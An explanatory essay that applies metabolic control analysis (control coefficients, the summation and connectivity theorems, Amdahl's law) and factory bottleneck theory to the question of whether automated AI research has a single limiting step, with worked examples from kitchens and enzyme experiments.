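# Is there a single bottleneck in automated AI development? Control coefficients from metabolism applied to AI research

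## What would it mean for one step to limit AI development?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use their own models for a growing share of this work. Better models could do better research, which would produce still better models, and forecasters want to know how fast this loop could run. Their answers often depend on a supposed bottleneck, a single factor such as computing power or human judgement that would hold back progress however fast everything else went.

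People use "bottleneck" in at least three senses, and a step can be the bottleneck in one sense while making no difference at all in another.

### How a frontier model improves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large neural network that learns from text and other data during long training runs on specialised chips. Much of the research at a company like OpenAI consists of finding improvements and getting them into the next big training run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks this work into more than sixty tasks in six phases. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted something similar but much more detailed for AI research. OpenAI used the same six phases in its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, to sort what its researchers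 delegate to AI.

Suppose somebody has an idea for a better training method. People first decide whether it deserves staff and computing time ahead of other ideas. They then design it in detail, plan a test, and build the code and datasets the test needs. They run the test, usually at small scale before trying anything expensive. Afterwards they analyse the results, judge whether the gain is real, and report their findings to colleagues, who decide what to try next. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. For large runs, however, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe researchers spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and using rules of thumb to intervene during the run.

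Epoch AI presents its list as a first attempt and warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow. Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses only two categories, engineering and research. This choice affects any claim about a limiting step, because a category that looks slow as a whole may contain a dozen tasks, only one of which is slow.

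Each phase is work done by people or machines, and most phases need several inputs. These inputs are researchers, AI agents, computing power and data. Agents are programs built on a model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The computing power that runs them is called inference compute. Experiment compute is used for research runs, and training compute is used for the company's final training of a model for release.

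*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how these fit together. Researchers, agents and experiment compute produce better algorithms, meaning better ways of training. Combined with training compute and data, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which makes for better agents, and these help improve the algorithms further. The gains from algorithms alone have been large. By one simple measure in the paper, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

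Any of the inputs could run short, and experts disagree about which one will. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in eleven conversations and data in five. Many of the researchers thought AI systems lacked creativity, but two said that producing ideas is easy and telling the good ones from the bad is hard. Whether data will run short is also disputed. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most algorithmic progress makes a given amount of data go further. If so, a data shortage would matter much less.

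### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from different uses of the word "bottleneck." Even factory engineers, who have worried about bottlenecks for much longer than AI forecasters have, use the word in more than one way.

Often it means the slowest step. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, considers a row of machines with unlimited storage space between them. Each part passes through every machine in turn. The production rate *P* of the whole line is then the rate of its slowest machine:

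$$P = \min_i \; \frac{1}{\tau_i}\left(\frac{\text{MTTF}_i}{\text{MTTF}_i+\text{MTTR}_i}\right)$$

Here τ is the time a machine takes per part, MTTF is its average running time before a breakdown, and MTTR is the average repair time. The bracket is the fraction of time the machine works. A machine that takes one minute per part but is broken a third of the time makes 40 parts an hour, while a reliable machine that takes 80 seconds per part makes 45. Anthropic has this sense in mind when it warns that code review will set the pace if people cannot review code as quickly as its model, Claude, can write it.

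"Bottleneck" can also mean the scarcest input. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers imagined a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times the mental labour, but its compute for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. They still guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. If compute were a limit of the kind in Gershwin's formula, progress would not speed up at all. The researchers expected the extra labour to get more out of the same chips through fewer subtle bugs, better-chosen experiments and stopping unpromising runs early. The evidence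 for these numbers is weak because it comes from only five people, all very unsure and all from the interviewers' own professional networks. But the interviews show that even when one input is the scarcest, increasing the others can still bring gains.

In the remaining sense, the bottleneck is the step whose improvement would help most. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define it as the machine whose speed the whole line's performance is most sensitive to. Biller, Li and colleagues, some of them engineers at General Motors, describe it more simply in *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework* as the machine with the strongest effect on the system's throughput. This sense is the most useful for deciding where to spend money, but also the hardest to apply. Kuo and colleagues admit that nobody can measure these sensitivities while the line is running,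 or calculate them efficiently beforehand, so they developed an indirect method. An AI company has the same problem, since it can hardly speed up one phase of its research while holding all the others constant.

The example of a small kitchen shows how the three differ. A cook works alone making apple pies for ten hours a day, with an oven that holds one pie at a time. While one pie bakes, the cook prepares the next. Peeling the apples and making the pastry takes 50 minutes per pie, so the kitchen produces 12 pies a day, although the oven could bake 15.

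| Step | Minutes per pie | What it occupies | Extra pies if this step alone goes 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling apples | 30 | the cook | about 0.6% |
| Making pastry | 20 | the cook | about 0.4% |
| Baking | 40 | the oven | none |

Baking takes longer than either of the other steps. It also has the lowest rate in Gershwin's terms, because a cook who did nothing but peel could peel enough for 20 pies a day, more than the oven could bake. Yet a faster oven would not produce more pies, since the oven already stands empty for ten minutes out of every fifty. The scarcest input is the cook's time, and the step most worth improving is peeling, even though it is not the slowest.

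If the cook gets a gadget that halves the peeling time, each pie takes 35 minutes of work. The cook could then make 17 pies a day, but the oven can still bake only 15, so output rises from 12 to 15. Baking is now the slowest step, the oven is the scarcest input, and a better oven would help most. Cases like this, where all three senses agree, may be why people seldom separate them.

### One moving limit, or control shared among many steps

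The kitchen also contains, in miniature, two rival pictures of how AI R&D works.

If AI development has a single limit, one step or input sets the pace at any given time. Relieving it speeds up progress until another step or input becomes the limit, as the oven took over from the cook. OpenAI describes its own research partly in these terms. As automation proceeds, it expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it thinks compute may matter more as other constraints ease. Anthropic's warning about code review follows the same pattern, with the limit moving from writing code to checking it.

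On the shared-control picture, many steps affect the pace at once, each to its own degree. As long as the oven has time to spare, speeding up either peeling or pastry-making yields more pies, though speeding up peeling helps more. The shares of control can be very unequal, and they can shift as conditions change. The single-limit picture is the extreme case in which one step has all the control, so the disagreement is over how unequal the shares are.

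*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts on AI R&D kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. One of these models is named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a system. In this model, AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, while others, such as inventing whole new research programmes, stay with people and limit overall progress. Toner and colleagues note that Amdahl's law describes diminishing returns. When tasks follow one another, speeding up one of them saves at most the time it used to take. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project finishes in half the time. So although people cite the law for hard bottlenecks, it implies that speeding up any task that takes time gives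 a partial gain.

Whether a single step limits AI development or several steps share control makes a large difference to a forecaster. Suppose agents make the build phase ten times faster and nothing else changes. If experiment compute is the single limit, models improve no faster than before, and finished code waits for chips. If the build phase shares control with other steps, progress speeds up by less than ten times, and the forecaster has to work out by how much.

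Existing estimates do not settle which is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research at leading AI companies in two ways and gets opposite results. Both models estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another and is zero when no replacement is possible. In the baseline model, research compute and mental labour replace each other easily, so abundant AI labour could drive rapid progress without many more chips. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives a σ of about zero, so more labour would achieve little unless compute also grew.

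Watching AI progress may not settle the question either. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. People who expect fast progress can predict that AI will leap ahead on a task it does badly once better tools arrive, while those who expect slow progress can reply that a task AI has mastered was one of the easy ones. Both argue from the state of single tasks, but they disagree about how much AI development as a whole responds to each task, which one could in principle measure.

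Biochemists had much the same argument about metabolic pathways, the chains of chemical reactions by which cells turn one substance into another. For a long time they looked for the one reaction that set the pace of each chain. Metabolic control analysis, the field that came out of that argument, studies the question by experiment. Researchers slightly change the activity of one enzyme and measure how much the flow through the whole chain changes, which shows how much that enzyme controls the flow. The field's founders built the theory for enzymes, so applying it to AI R&D is an adaptation. AI forecasters do not appear to have taken it up by name, and a research laboratory differs from a cell in ways that could make the theory fail.

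## What is a control coefficient, and why do the coefficients add up to one?

Almost every reaction in a living cell depends on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up the reaction without being changed itself. Yeast makes alcohol from sugar through a metabolic pathway of about a dozen reactions, each with its own enzyme and each starting from what the previous one produced. The substances between the start and end of a pathway are called its intermediates.

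If the starting material keeps arriving and the product keeps leaving, the pathway usually settles into a steady state, in which every intermediate forms as fast as the next reaction uses it up. Concentrations then stay constant while material flows through at a rate called the flux, *J*. In a pathway without branches, the flux has to be the same at every step, since otherwise some intermediate would pile up or run out. LibreTexts' *The Flux Control Coefficient*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the term "rate-limiting" somewhat misleading because all the enzymes in the chain work at the same rate at steady state. Speeding up one enzyme may still increase the flux more than speeding up another, but comparing their steady-state rates can't show which.

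### From the slowest factor to shared control

The search for a slowest step goes back to the plant physiologist F. F. Blackman, who in 1905 stated as an axiom that a process depending on several factors is "limited by the pace of the slowest factor". Biochemists applied the axiom to metabolism and looked for the "master reaction" of each pathway.

Some chemical reactions behave like this. *Driving natural systems*, a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London, gives the example of nitrogen dioxide reacting with carbon monoxide to form nitric oxide and carbon dioxide. The rate depends only on the amount of nitrogen dioxide, so adding more carbon monoxide doesn't speed up the reaction. This is probably because two molecules of nitrogen dioxide first react slowly with each other, and the carbon monoxide reacts only in a later, fast step.

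Alan Burton argued in 1936 that the principle of the master reaction did not apply to reaction chains at steady state. In the late 1950s Joseph Higgins, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, began to measure how strongly a small change in one part of a pathway affected another. Two groups independently built a full theory on this idea. Henrik Kacser and James Burns, in Edinburgh, published *The control of flux* in 1973, and Reinhart Heinrich and Tom Rapoport, in East Berlin, published *A Linear Steady-State Treatment of Enzymatic Chains* in 1974. Michael Savageau developed a closely related theory at about the same time, and *A Simple Comparison of Biochemical Systems Theory and Metabolic Control Analysis* (Sauro, 2024) shows that the two theories give identical results for a simple chain.

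Kacser and Burns used the term "sensitivity coefficients" and Heinrich and Rapoport used "control strength", until biochemists from both camps agreed on common terms in the 1980s. Both pairs of founders asked how much each step limits a pathway, rather than which step limits it.

### The definition

Suppose an experimenter raises the amount of one enzyme by 1%, leaves the other enzymes alone, waits for the pathway to reach a new steady state and measures the flux again. If the flux has gone up by 0.3%, that enzyme's control coefficient is 0.3. For a very small change,

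$$C_i = \frac{dJ/J}{de_i/e_i} = \frac{d \ln J}{d \ln e_i}$$

where *e*ᵢ is the activity of enzyme *i* and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms are there because a small change in the logarithm of a quantity is the same thing as a small percentage change in the quantity itself. Percentages have no units, so one can compare enzymes that have nothing else in common.

A coefficient of 1 means that the flux rises in proportion to the amount of enzyme, and a coefficient of 0 means that adding more of the enzyme does not change the flux. In a pathway that followed Blackman's axiom, one enzyme would have a coefficient of 1 and all the others 0. In the previous section's kitchen, the control coefficients were 0.6 for peeling, 0.4 for making pastry and 0 for baking.

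The experimenter keeps the other enzymes constant but lets the intermediates change. If one enzyme speeds up, the substance it consumes becomes scarcer and the substance it produces becomes more plentiful, so the neighbouring enzymes change speed in response. A control coefficient measures how much the first enzyme's change affects the pathway's overall rate after these adjustments.

### Two derivations of the sum

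Kacser and Burns first reached the summation theorem through a thought experiment, and DBK Group's online introduction, *Control coefficients and rate-limiting steps*, gives a short version. In it, the amount of every enzyme in the system rises by 1% at once. Each intermediate then forms 1% faster, but the cell also uses it up 1% faster, so its concentration stays the same. Because the concentrations don't change, every reaction runs 1% faster and the flux rises by exactly 1%.

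Now make the same change one enzyme at a time. Raising the first enzyme by 1% adds *C*₁ percent to the flux, raising the next adds *C*₂ percent, and so on. For small changes these effects simply add up, and together they have to come to the same 1%:

$$C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n = 1$$

Westerhoff (2023), in *Summation Laws in Biological Systems*, derives the same result by changing the unit of time. Making every process in a cell 1% faster is equivalent to measuring time in a unit that is 1% longer. A flux is an amount per unit of time, so it rises by 1%, and its control coefficients must add up to one. A concentration doesn't depend on the unit of time, so it stays the same, and its control coefficients must add up to zero. If speeding up one enzyme raises the concentration of an intermediate, speeding up at least one other must lower it.

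The other derivation uses a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler about functions that scale in proportion. The thought experiment showed that multiplying every enzyme by some factor λ multiplies the flux by λ as well:

$$J(\lambda e_1, \lambda e_2, \dots, \lambda e_n) = \lambda \, J(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to λ and then set λ to 1:

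$$e_1\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_1} + e_2\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_2} + \dots + e_n\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_n} = J$$

Dividing by *J* turns each term on the left into a control coefficient and the right-hand side into 1. More generally, Euler's theorem implies that if multiplying all the inputs by λ multiplies the output by λ raised to some power *m*, the coefficients add up to *m*. They add up to one in metabolism because *m* is 1 there.

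Neither derivation depends on the shape of the pathway. Liu (2025), in *Simple Proofs of the Summation and Connectivity Theorems in Metabolic Control Analysis*, found the published proofs hard to follow and wrote proofs of only a few lines. He then applied them to a branched pathway with five enzymes and to a chain whose end product inhibits its first enzyme, and the flux coefficients add up to one in both.

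The theorem has conditions that matter when applying it outside biochemistry. One is that the sum must include every process that affects the flux. Westerhoff stresses that this means the cell's entire reaction network, because an enzyme outside the pathway can have a large share of the control over it. If an experimenter measures only the obvious enzymes and gets a total of 0.7, other processes in the cell probably account for the missing 0.3.

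The sum also depends on how material enters the system. According to *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks*, doubling every enzyme doubles every flux if the concentrations at the ends of the system stay constant and nothing injects material at a set rate. If a pump instead feeds ten units a minute into an unbranched chain, ten units a minute must come out at steady state, whatever the enzymes do. The enzymes' coefficients are then all zero, and so is their sum, because the pump alone controls the flux and the sum doesn't include it.

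The theorem also requires each step to speed up in proportion to how far the experimenter turns it up. A reaction's speed is not always proportional to the amount of enzyme. Ottaway claimed in 1976 that the theorem fails when enzymes are plentiful compared with the substances they work on. Heinrich, Rapoport and Rapoport (1977), in *Metabolic Regulation and Mathematical Models*, replied that this is a problem only if control is defined by the amount of enzyme. The theorem holds if control is defined, as they defined it, by the speed of the step itself.

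The plain version of the theorem applies to steady states. Westerhoff's more general version adds a term for how the flux changes over time. In a system that started from rest, the coefficients add up to more than one while the flux is rising and to less than one while it is falling.

The theorem does not prove that several steps share control, because coefficients of 1, 0 and 0 add up to one, as do 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A chain with an irreversible first step is a counterexample to the argument in LibreTexts that the enzymes in a pathway must all share control because they are linked. Only experiments can show how control is distributed in a real pathway.

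### A chain with three steps

In the simplest kind of pathway one can work out the coefficients exactly. Suppose that each reaction runs equally easily in both directions and that its net rate is proportional to the drop in concentration from one side of it to the other, much as the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. At steady state every step carries the same flux, so a step with little enzyme needs a bigger drop to carry it. The drops have to add up to the whole difference in concentration between the two ends, *D*, which gives

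$$J = \frac{D}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}$$

Here *t* is a time cost for each step, and it halves if the amount of enzyme doubles. Each control coefficient is then the step's share of the total time cost:

$$C_i = \frac{t_i}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}$$

Heinrich and Rapoport derived a more general formula, in which control also depends on how easily each reaction runs backwards. When both directions are equally easy, Heinrich and colleagues conclude that "the slowest enzymes have the greatest influence on the flux". Blackman was therefore partly right about such chains, since the slowest step has the most control, though not necessarily all of it.

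If steps A, B and C take 5, 3 and 2 minutes, the total is 10 minutes, so their control coefficients are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to one person who does three jobs in turn and finishes an item every 10 minutes, as the cook did with two jobs.

If step A doubles in speed, its time falls to 2.5 minutes and the total to 7.5 minutes, so the flux rises by a third. The coefficients become 2.5/7.5, 3/7.5 and 2/7.5, or about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

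| Speed of step A | Flux | Control of A | Control of B | Control of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| no time at all | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Step A started with as much control as the other two steps together. After A is doubled once, step B has more control than A, although B itself hasn't changed. If the experimenter had ranked the steps once and kept improving A, most of the later effort would have been wasted. Westerhoff describes the same effect in biotechnology. Activating a limiting enzyme reduces its control coefficient, and because the coefficients still add up to one, some other process becomes more limiting.

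### Large changes and Amdahl's law

A control coefficient describes a very small change, while forecasters and engineers usually care about large ones. For a chain in which time costs add up, there is an exact formula. Suppose one step has control coefficient *C* and becomes *r* times as fast. It used to take up a fraction *C* of the total time, and now it takes up *C*/*r* of the old total. The rest, 1 − *C*, stays as it was. The flux is inversely proportional to the total time, so

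$$\frac{J'}{J} = \frac{1}{(1 - C) + C/r} = \frac{1}{1 - C\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)}$$

where *J*′ is the new flux. However large *r* becomes, the flux can never grow by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - C}$$

With *C* = 0.5 the ceiling is 2, with *C* = 0.2 it is 1.25, and with *C* = 0.9 it is 10.

The formula is Amdahl's law, with *C* in place of the fraction of a program's running time spent on the part that gets faster. So the experts at the 2025 workshop who used Amdahl's law to argue about AI R&D were already using control coefficients, for the special case in which a step's control equals its share of the time.

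You can't predict the effect of a large speedup from the coefficient alone, because the coefficient changes as the step speeds up. Making step A ten times as fast lowers its coefficient from 0.5 to 0.09 and raises the flux by a factor of 1.8. If the coefficient stayed at 0.5, the flux would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

If several steps change at once, the old shares of time still do the work:

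$$\frac{J'}{J} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{C_1}{r_1} + \dfrac{C_2}{r_2} + \dots + \dfrac{C_n}{r_n}}$$

Making A ten times as fast and B twice as fast multiplies the flux by 1/(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.2), or 2.5. Making every step *r* times as fast multiplies the flux by *r*. This is the summation theorem for a change of any size.

The formula also works for slowdowns, and it helps explain why people who inherit one broken copy of the gene for an enzyme often have about half the usual amount of the enzyme but no symptoms. In 1981 Kacser and Burns accounted for this with the summation theorem. The coefficients add up to one and a network has many enzymes, so the average coefficient must be small. In a chain of twenty equal steps each coefficient is 0.05, and halving the speed of one step (*r* = 0.5) reduces the flux by less than 5%.

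All of this assumes that the total time is the sum of the times for each step and that no step can replace another. Where one input can replace another, the ceiling may be much higher or may not exist.

### From single enzymes to the whole pathway

The three-step example assumed that we knew how long each step takes. Kacser and Burns's connectivity theorem helps biochemists calculate control from the properties of individual enzymes. It also requires the elasticity of each step, which is the percentage change in the step's own rate when the concentration of a substance around it rises by 1% and nothing else changes. Sauro notes that the word comes from economics, where elasticities describe supply and demand.

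A simple example is a pathway with a single intermediate, X, which a supply enzyme makes and a demand enzyme uses up. If the amount of X rises by 1%, the supply enzyme works 0.25% slower because its product inhibits it, and the demand enzyme works 0.75% faster because it has more X to work on. The elasticities are therefore −0.25 and 0.75.

If the supply enzyme increases by 1%, the cell at first makes X faster than it uses it. X builds up, which slows supply and speeds up demand until the two match again, when X has risen by 1%. Supply has then gained 1% from the extra enzyme and lost 0.25% from the extra X, while demand has gained 0.75%, so the flux through both is 0.75% higher. If the demand enzyme increases by 1% instead, X falls by 1%. Demand gains 1% from the extra enzyme and loses 0.75% from the fall in X, while supply gains 0.25%, so the flux rises by 0.25%. The control coefficients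 are therefore 0.75 for the supply enzyme and 0.25 for the demand enzyme.

The connectivity theorem gives these numbers without following X up and down. For any intermediate,

$$C_1 \varepsilon_1 + C_2 \varepsilon_2 + \dots + C_n \varepsilon_n = 0$$

where ε is each step's elasticity with respect to that intermediate. In the example, 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

The proof is another thought experiment. The summation proof left the intermediates unchanged, but this time the experimenter changes the enzymes so that an intermediate shifts while the flux stays the same. If the experimenter raises the supply enzyme by 0.25%, cuts the demand enzyme by 0.75%, and X rises by 1%, both steps run at their old rates, so the pathway is in a steady state with more X and the same flux. The effects of the two enzyme changes on the flux must therefore cancel out, which is possible only if the supply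 enzyme has three times as much control as the demand enzyme. Since the two coefficients add up to one, they must be 0.75 for supply and 0.25 for demand.

Steps that respond strongly to their surroundings generally have little control. Slides from Imperial College London apply this rule to enolase and pyruvate kinase, two neighbouring enzymes in the breakdown of sugar. Apart from the sign, the ratio of their control coefficients is the inverse of the ratio of their elasticities, which measure how strongly each enzyme responds. An enzyme with a large elasticity has less control because it adjusts to changes in its neighbours, whereas neighbours have to adjust to an enzyme that doesn't respond to them.

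In the extreme case, the rule produces a single bottleneck, which may not be the slowest step. If the first reaction in a chain is practically irreversible and nothing further down affects it, its elasticities towards all the intermediates are zero and its control coefficient is 1. Heinrich and colleagues point out that later enzymes then have no influence on the flux even if they are slow, because material builds up in front of a slow enzyme until it works as fast as the supply arrives. They call the result "almost trivial" and complain that experimenters had often credited control to enzymes beyond an irreversible step without showing that any signal travelled back.

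### Feedback moves control downstream

Many pathways have feedback. Typically the end product inhibits the first enzyme, so the cell does not make much more than it needs.

In the example with X, suppose that X also inhibits the supply enzyme, so that 1% more X now slows supply by 2.25% instead of 0.25%. The connectivity theorem then gives the supply enzyme a coefficient of 0.25 and the demand enzyme one of 0.75, the reverse of their earlier values. Adding 1% to the supply enzyme now raises X by only a third of a percent, but that extra X slows supply enough to cancel three quarters of the gain. Adding 1% to the demand enzyme lowers X by a third of a percent, which reduces the inhibition and speeds up the supply enzyme by 0.75%.

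LibreTexts uses feedback to argue against textbooks that describe the first step of a pathway as the rate-limiting one. If the end product inhibits the first enzyme, any enzyme that removes the end product also helps to set the flux. Adding more of a heavily regulated enzyme may raise the flux very little because of that regulation, even though the enzyme looks like the obvious place to intervene.

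### The response coefficient

Drugs, nutrients and hormones also change fluxes, although they do it by acting on enzymes. The response coefficient, *R*, is the percentage change in the flux for a 1% change in some outside influence, and it is a product of two things:

$$R = C_i \times \varepsilon_i$$

Here ε is the elasticity of step *i* with respect to the outside influence. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that an enzyme matters for regulation only if it affects the flux and is itself affected by something.

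Suppose that 1% more of some nutrient makes the supply enzyme 0.4% faster. The response coefficient is then 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3, without feedback inhibition and 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1, with it. The nutrient speeds up the enzyme equally in both cases, but it raises the flux three times as much without feedback. If an outside influence acts on several enzymes, the response coefficient is the sum of the products for each enzyme. If 1% more of the nutrient made both enzymes 0.4% faster, the flux would rise by 0.4% with or without feedback.

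### One system, one operating point

Elasticities and control coefficients are both ratios of percentage changes, but an elasticity is a property of a single step and its immediate surroundings. *Tracing regulatory routes in metabolism using generalised supply-demand analysis* describes the control coefficient as a property of the system that depends on the other reactions and on the layout of the whole network. In the three-step chain, suppose a poison slows step C from 2 minutes to 10. The total rises to 18 minutes, and the control coefficient of step A drops from 0.5 to 0.28. Step A itself has not changed, so studying its enzyme in isolation could not have revealed the drop.

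Heinrich and colleagues show that a reaction cannot influence the flux if it is so fast that it stays close to equilibrium, the point at which it runs backwards as fast as it runs forwards. But a reaction far from equilibrium may have no influence either, so biochemists cannot use a popular shortcut, which was to look for reactions far from equilibrium and assume that these were the ones in control.

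A coefficient also holds only for one state of the system. DBK Group illustrates this with a graph of flux against the amount of one enzyme, where the control coefficient is the slope at a single point. When the enzyme is scarce, adding more raises the flux almost in proportion. As the amount increases, the curve flattens and the coefficient approaches zero. An enzyme can therefore be the main limit on a pathway in a starving cell and have no influence in a well-fed one.

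### Why some coefficients are negative

In a simple chain every coefficient lies between 0 and 1, but a branched pathway can have coefficients below 0 and above 1. For example, a cell might make 10 units of X a minute in an irreversible reaction, with two enzymes competing for X. One enzyme turns 6 units a minute into product P, the other turns 4 into product Q, and each works at a rate proportional to the amount of X.

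Raising the supply by 1% raises the flux to P by 1%. Raising the P enzyme by 1% raises that flux by only 0.4%, because the extra material has to come out of the 40% that was going to Q. Raising the Q enzyme by 1% lowers the flux to P by 0.4%. The control coefficients for the flux to P are therefore 1, 0.4 and −0.4, which still add up to one.

The coefficients can be much larger if the Q enzyme is saturated, meaning that it already works as fast as it can and takes 4 units however much X there is. Any extra supply then goes to P. Increasing supply by 1% adds 0.1 units, which is 1.67% of P's original 6 units, so the supply enzyme has a coefficient of 1.67. The P enzyme has a coefficient of 0 and the Q enzyme has one of −0.67. If Q took 9 of the 10 units, the coefficients for supply and Q would be 10 and −9.

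Heinrich and colleagues worked through a case like this because some biologists thought cells might use it as an amplifier. In their version, a second enzyme turns X back into the starting material, so small changes in either enzyme have large effects, but the cycle constantly wastes energy. DBK Group suggests reading control coefficients as percentages of the total control. This works for a simple chain, but in a branched network one step can have 1,000% of the control while another has minus 900%.

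## What did biologists find when they looked for the rate-limiting step?

To measure control coefficients in real cells, biologists can reduce an enzyme's activity by adding a chemical inhibitor or by disabling some of the cell's copies of the enzyme's gene. To increase its activity, they usually give the cell extra copies of the gene, a method called overexpression.

### Turning a step down

In an inhibitor titration, the researcher adds the inhibitor in small doses and, after each one, measures how active the enzyme still is and how fast the whole pathway runs (its flux). Kouril and Hollocks describe a version for living cells in *SOP_Inhibitor titration intact cells*. Their inhibitors bind to the enzyme permanently, so the researcher can expose the cells for a set time, change the medium to remove any unbound inhibitor, and then measure flux and enzyme activity in the same cells.

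Suppose the first small dose removes 5% of an enzyme's activity and the flux falls by 1%. The control coefficient is then about 0.2. Bigger doses exaggerate it, because an enzyme gains control as it becomes scarcer. By the formula for large changes in the previous section, halving the same enzyme would cut the flux by 17%, which looks like a coefficient of 0.33. Researchers therefore need the very start of the curve. (An AI company that loses part of its computing power for a few days goes through a cruder version of the same experiment.)

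In 1982, Groen and colleagues used titration on mitochondria from rat liver. Mitochondria are the compartments where cells burn fuel with oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. In *Summation Laws in Biological Systems*, Westerhoff cites the 1982 result as evidence that several steps usually share control, though not equally. *Control of mitochondrial respiration* (1983), by Tager, Wanders, Groen and colleagues, also used the new theory to work out how much control each step had.

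Most later titrations also found no step with a large coefficient. But nearly all of them used mitochondria removed from the cell, or cells with punctured membranes. In intact cells, cytochrome c oxidase, the enzyme that consumes oxygen, had much less spare capacity and a much larger coefficient. So even a careful measurement in a test tube may give the wrong coefficient for a living cell.

In 1981, Flint and colleagues studied how the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* makes arginine, one of the building blocks of proteins. They used genes instead of inhibitors to vary the amount of an enzyme. A mould can contain a mixture of nuclei, some with a working gene for the enzyme and some without, so the researchers could change the amount of enzyme by changing the mixture. Westerhoff cites both this experiment and Groen's in support of the same conclusion.

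In a related experiment on the same pathway, biologists changed the levels of all its enzymes at once. The flux to arginine rose by 14% in a strain where the enzymes increased about threefold, and fell by 16% in one where they decreased about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a joint control coefficient of only 0.12 to 0.16, so more than four fifths of the control must have been outside these enzymes. Most of it was probably in the mould's growth, which uses up the arginine. Arginine also inhibits an early enzyme of the pathway, which shifts control further towards growth.

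### More phosphofructokinase, no more alcohol

Biochemists long believed that phosphofructokinase, an early enzyme in glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar, was rate-limiting. As *The impact of metabolism on the adaptation of organisms to environmental change* recounts, this belief was behind the original explanation of why yeast begins to ferment glucose into alcohol within minutes of receiving it, even when it has plenty of oxygen. The change is too quick for the cell to have made new enzymes, so biochemists supposed that the cell switched phosphofructokinase into a more active form and that this sped up the rest of the pathway.

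If phosphofructokinase limited the rate of glycolysis, yeast with more of it should make alcohol faster. Schaaff and colleagues tested this in 1989 by overexpressing phosphofructokinase and seven other glycolytic enzymes. These included hexokinase and pyruvate kinase, which were also popular candidates because they catalyse irreversible steps. According to *Effect of the cancer specific shorter form of human 6-phosphofructo-1-kinase*, none of this affected the rate of alcohol production.

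Other groups then raised the levels of several enzymes at once. Raising phosphofructokinase together with a related enzyme that helps activate it did not increase the flux. Raising the enzymes of the lower half of the pathway did not increase it either, except during the first 15 minutes or so after the experimenters fed the yeast a pulse of glucose, which increased its demand for ATP.

Yeast does need phosphofructokinase. In *Mechanistic and applied study of phosphofructokinases, the “gatekeeper” of the glycolytic pathway*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deleted the genes for the enzyme's two kinds of subunit, one at a time. One deletion reduced the yeast's maximum growth rate by about 54%, and the other by about 15%. An enzyme can be essential and still have little control at its normal level, where the curve of flux against enzyme level has flattened. *Intelligent host engineering for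 metabolic flux optimisation in biotechnology* (2021) adds that the curve may even turn down at high enzyme levels, since a cell that makes too much of one protein has less capacity to make others. A failed overexpression experiment is therefore weaker evidence of low control than a titration, because the burden of making the extra enzyme may have hidden a small benefit.

*The return of metabolism*, a 2025 review of glycolysis, attributes the many failed boosts to an almost equal division of control among all the enzymes of the pathway, a conclusion that comes from mathematical models. In a chain of twelve equal steps, doubling one would raise the flux by only 4%, which an experimenter could easily miss. The failed group boosts fit this explanation less well, because doubling five of the twelve should add 26%. The review also points out that yeast could hardly raise all of its glycolytic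 enzymes at once, because they already make up a large part of the cell's protein and the cell would have to make less of something else.

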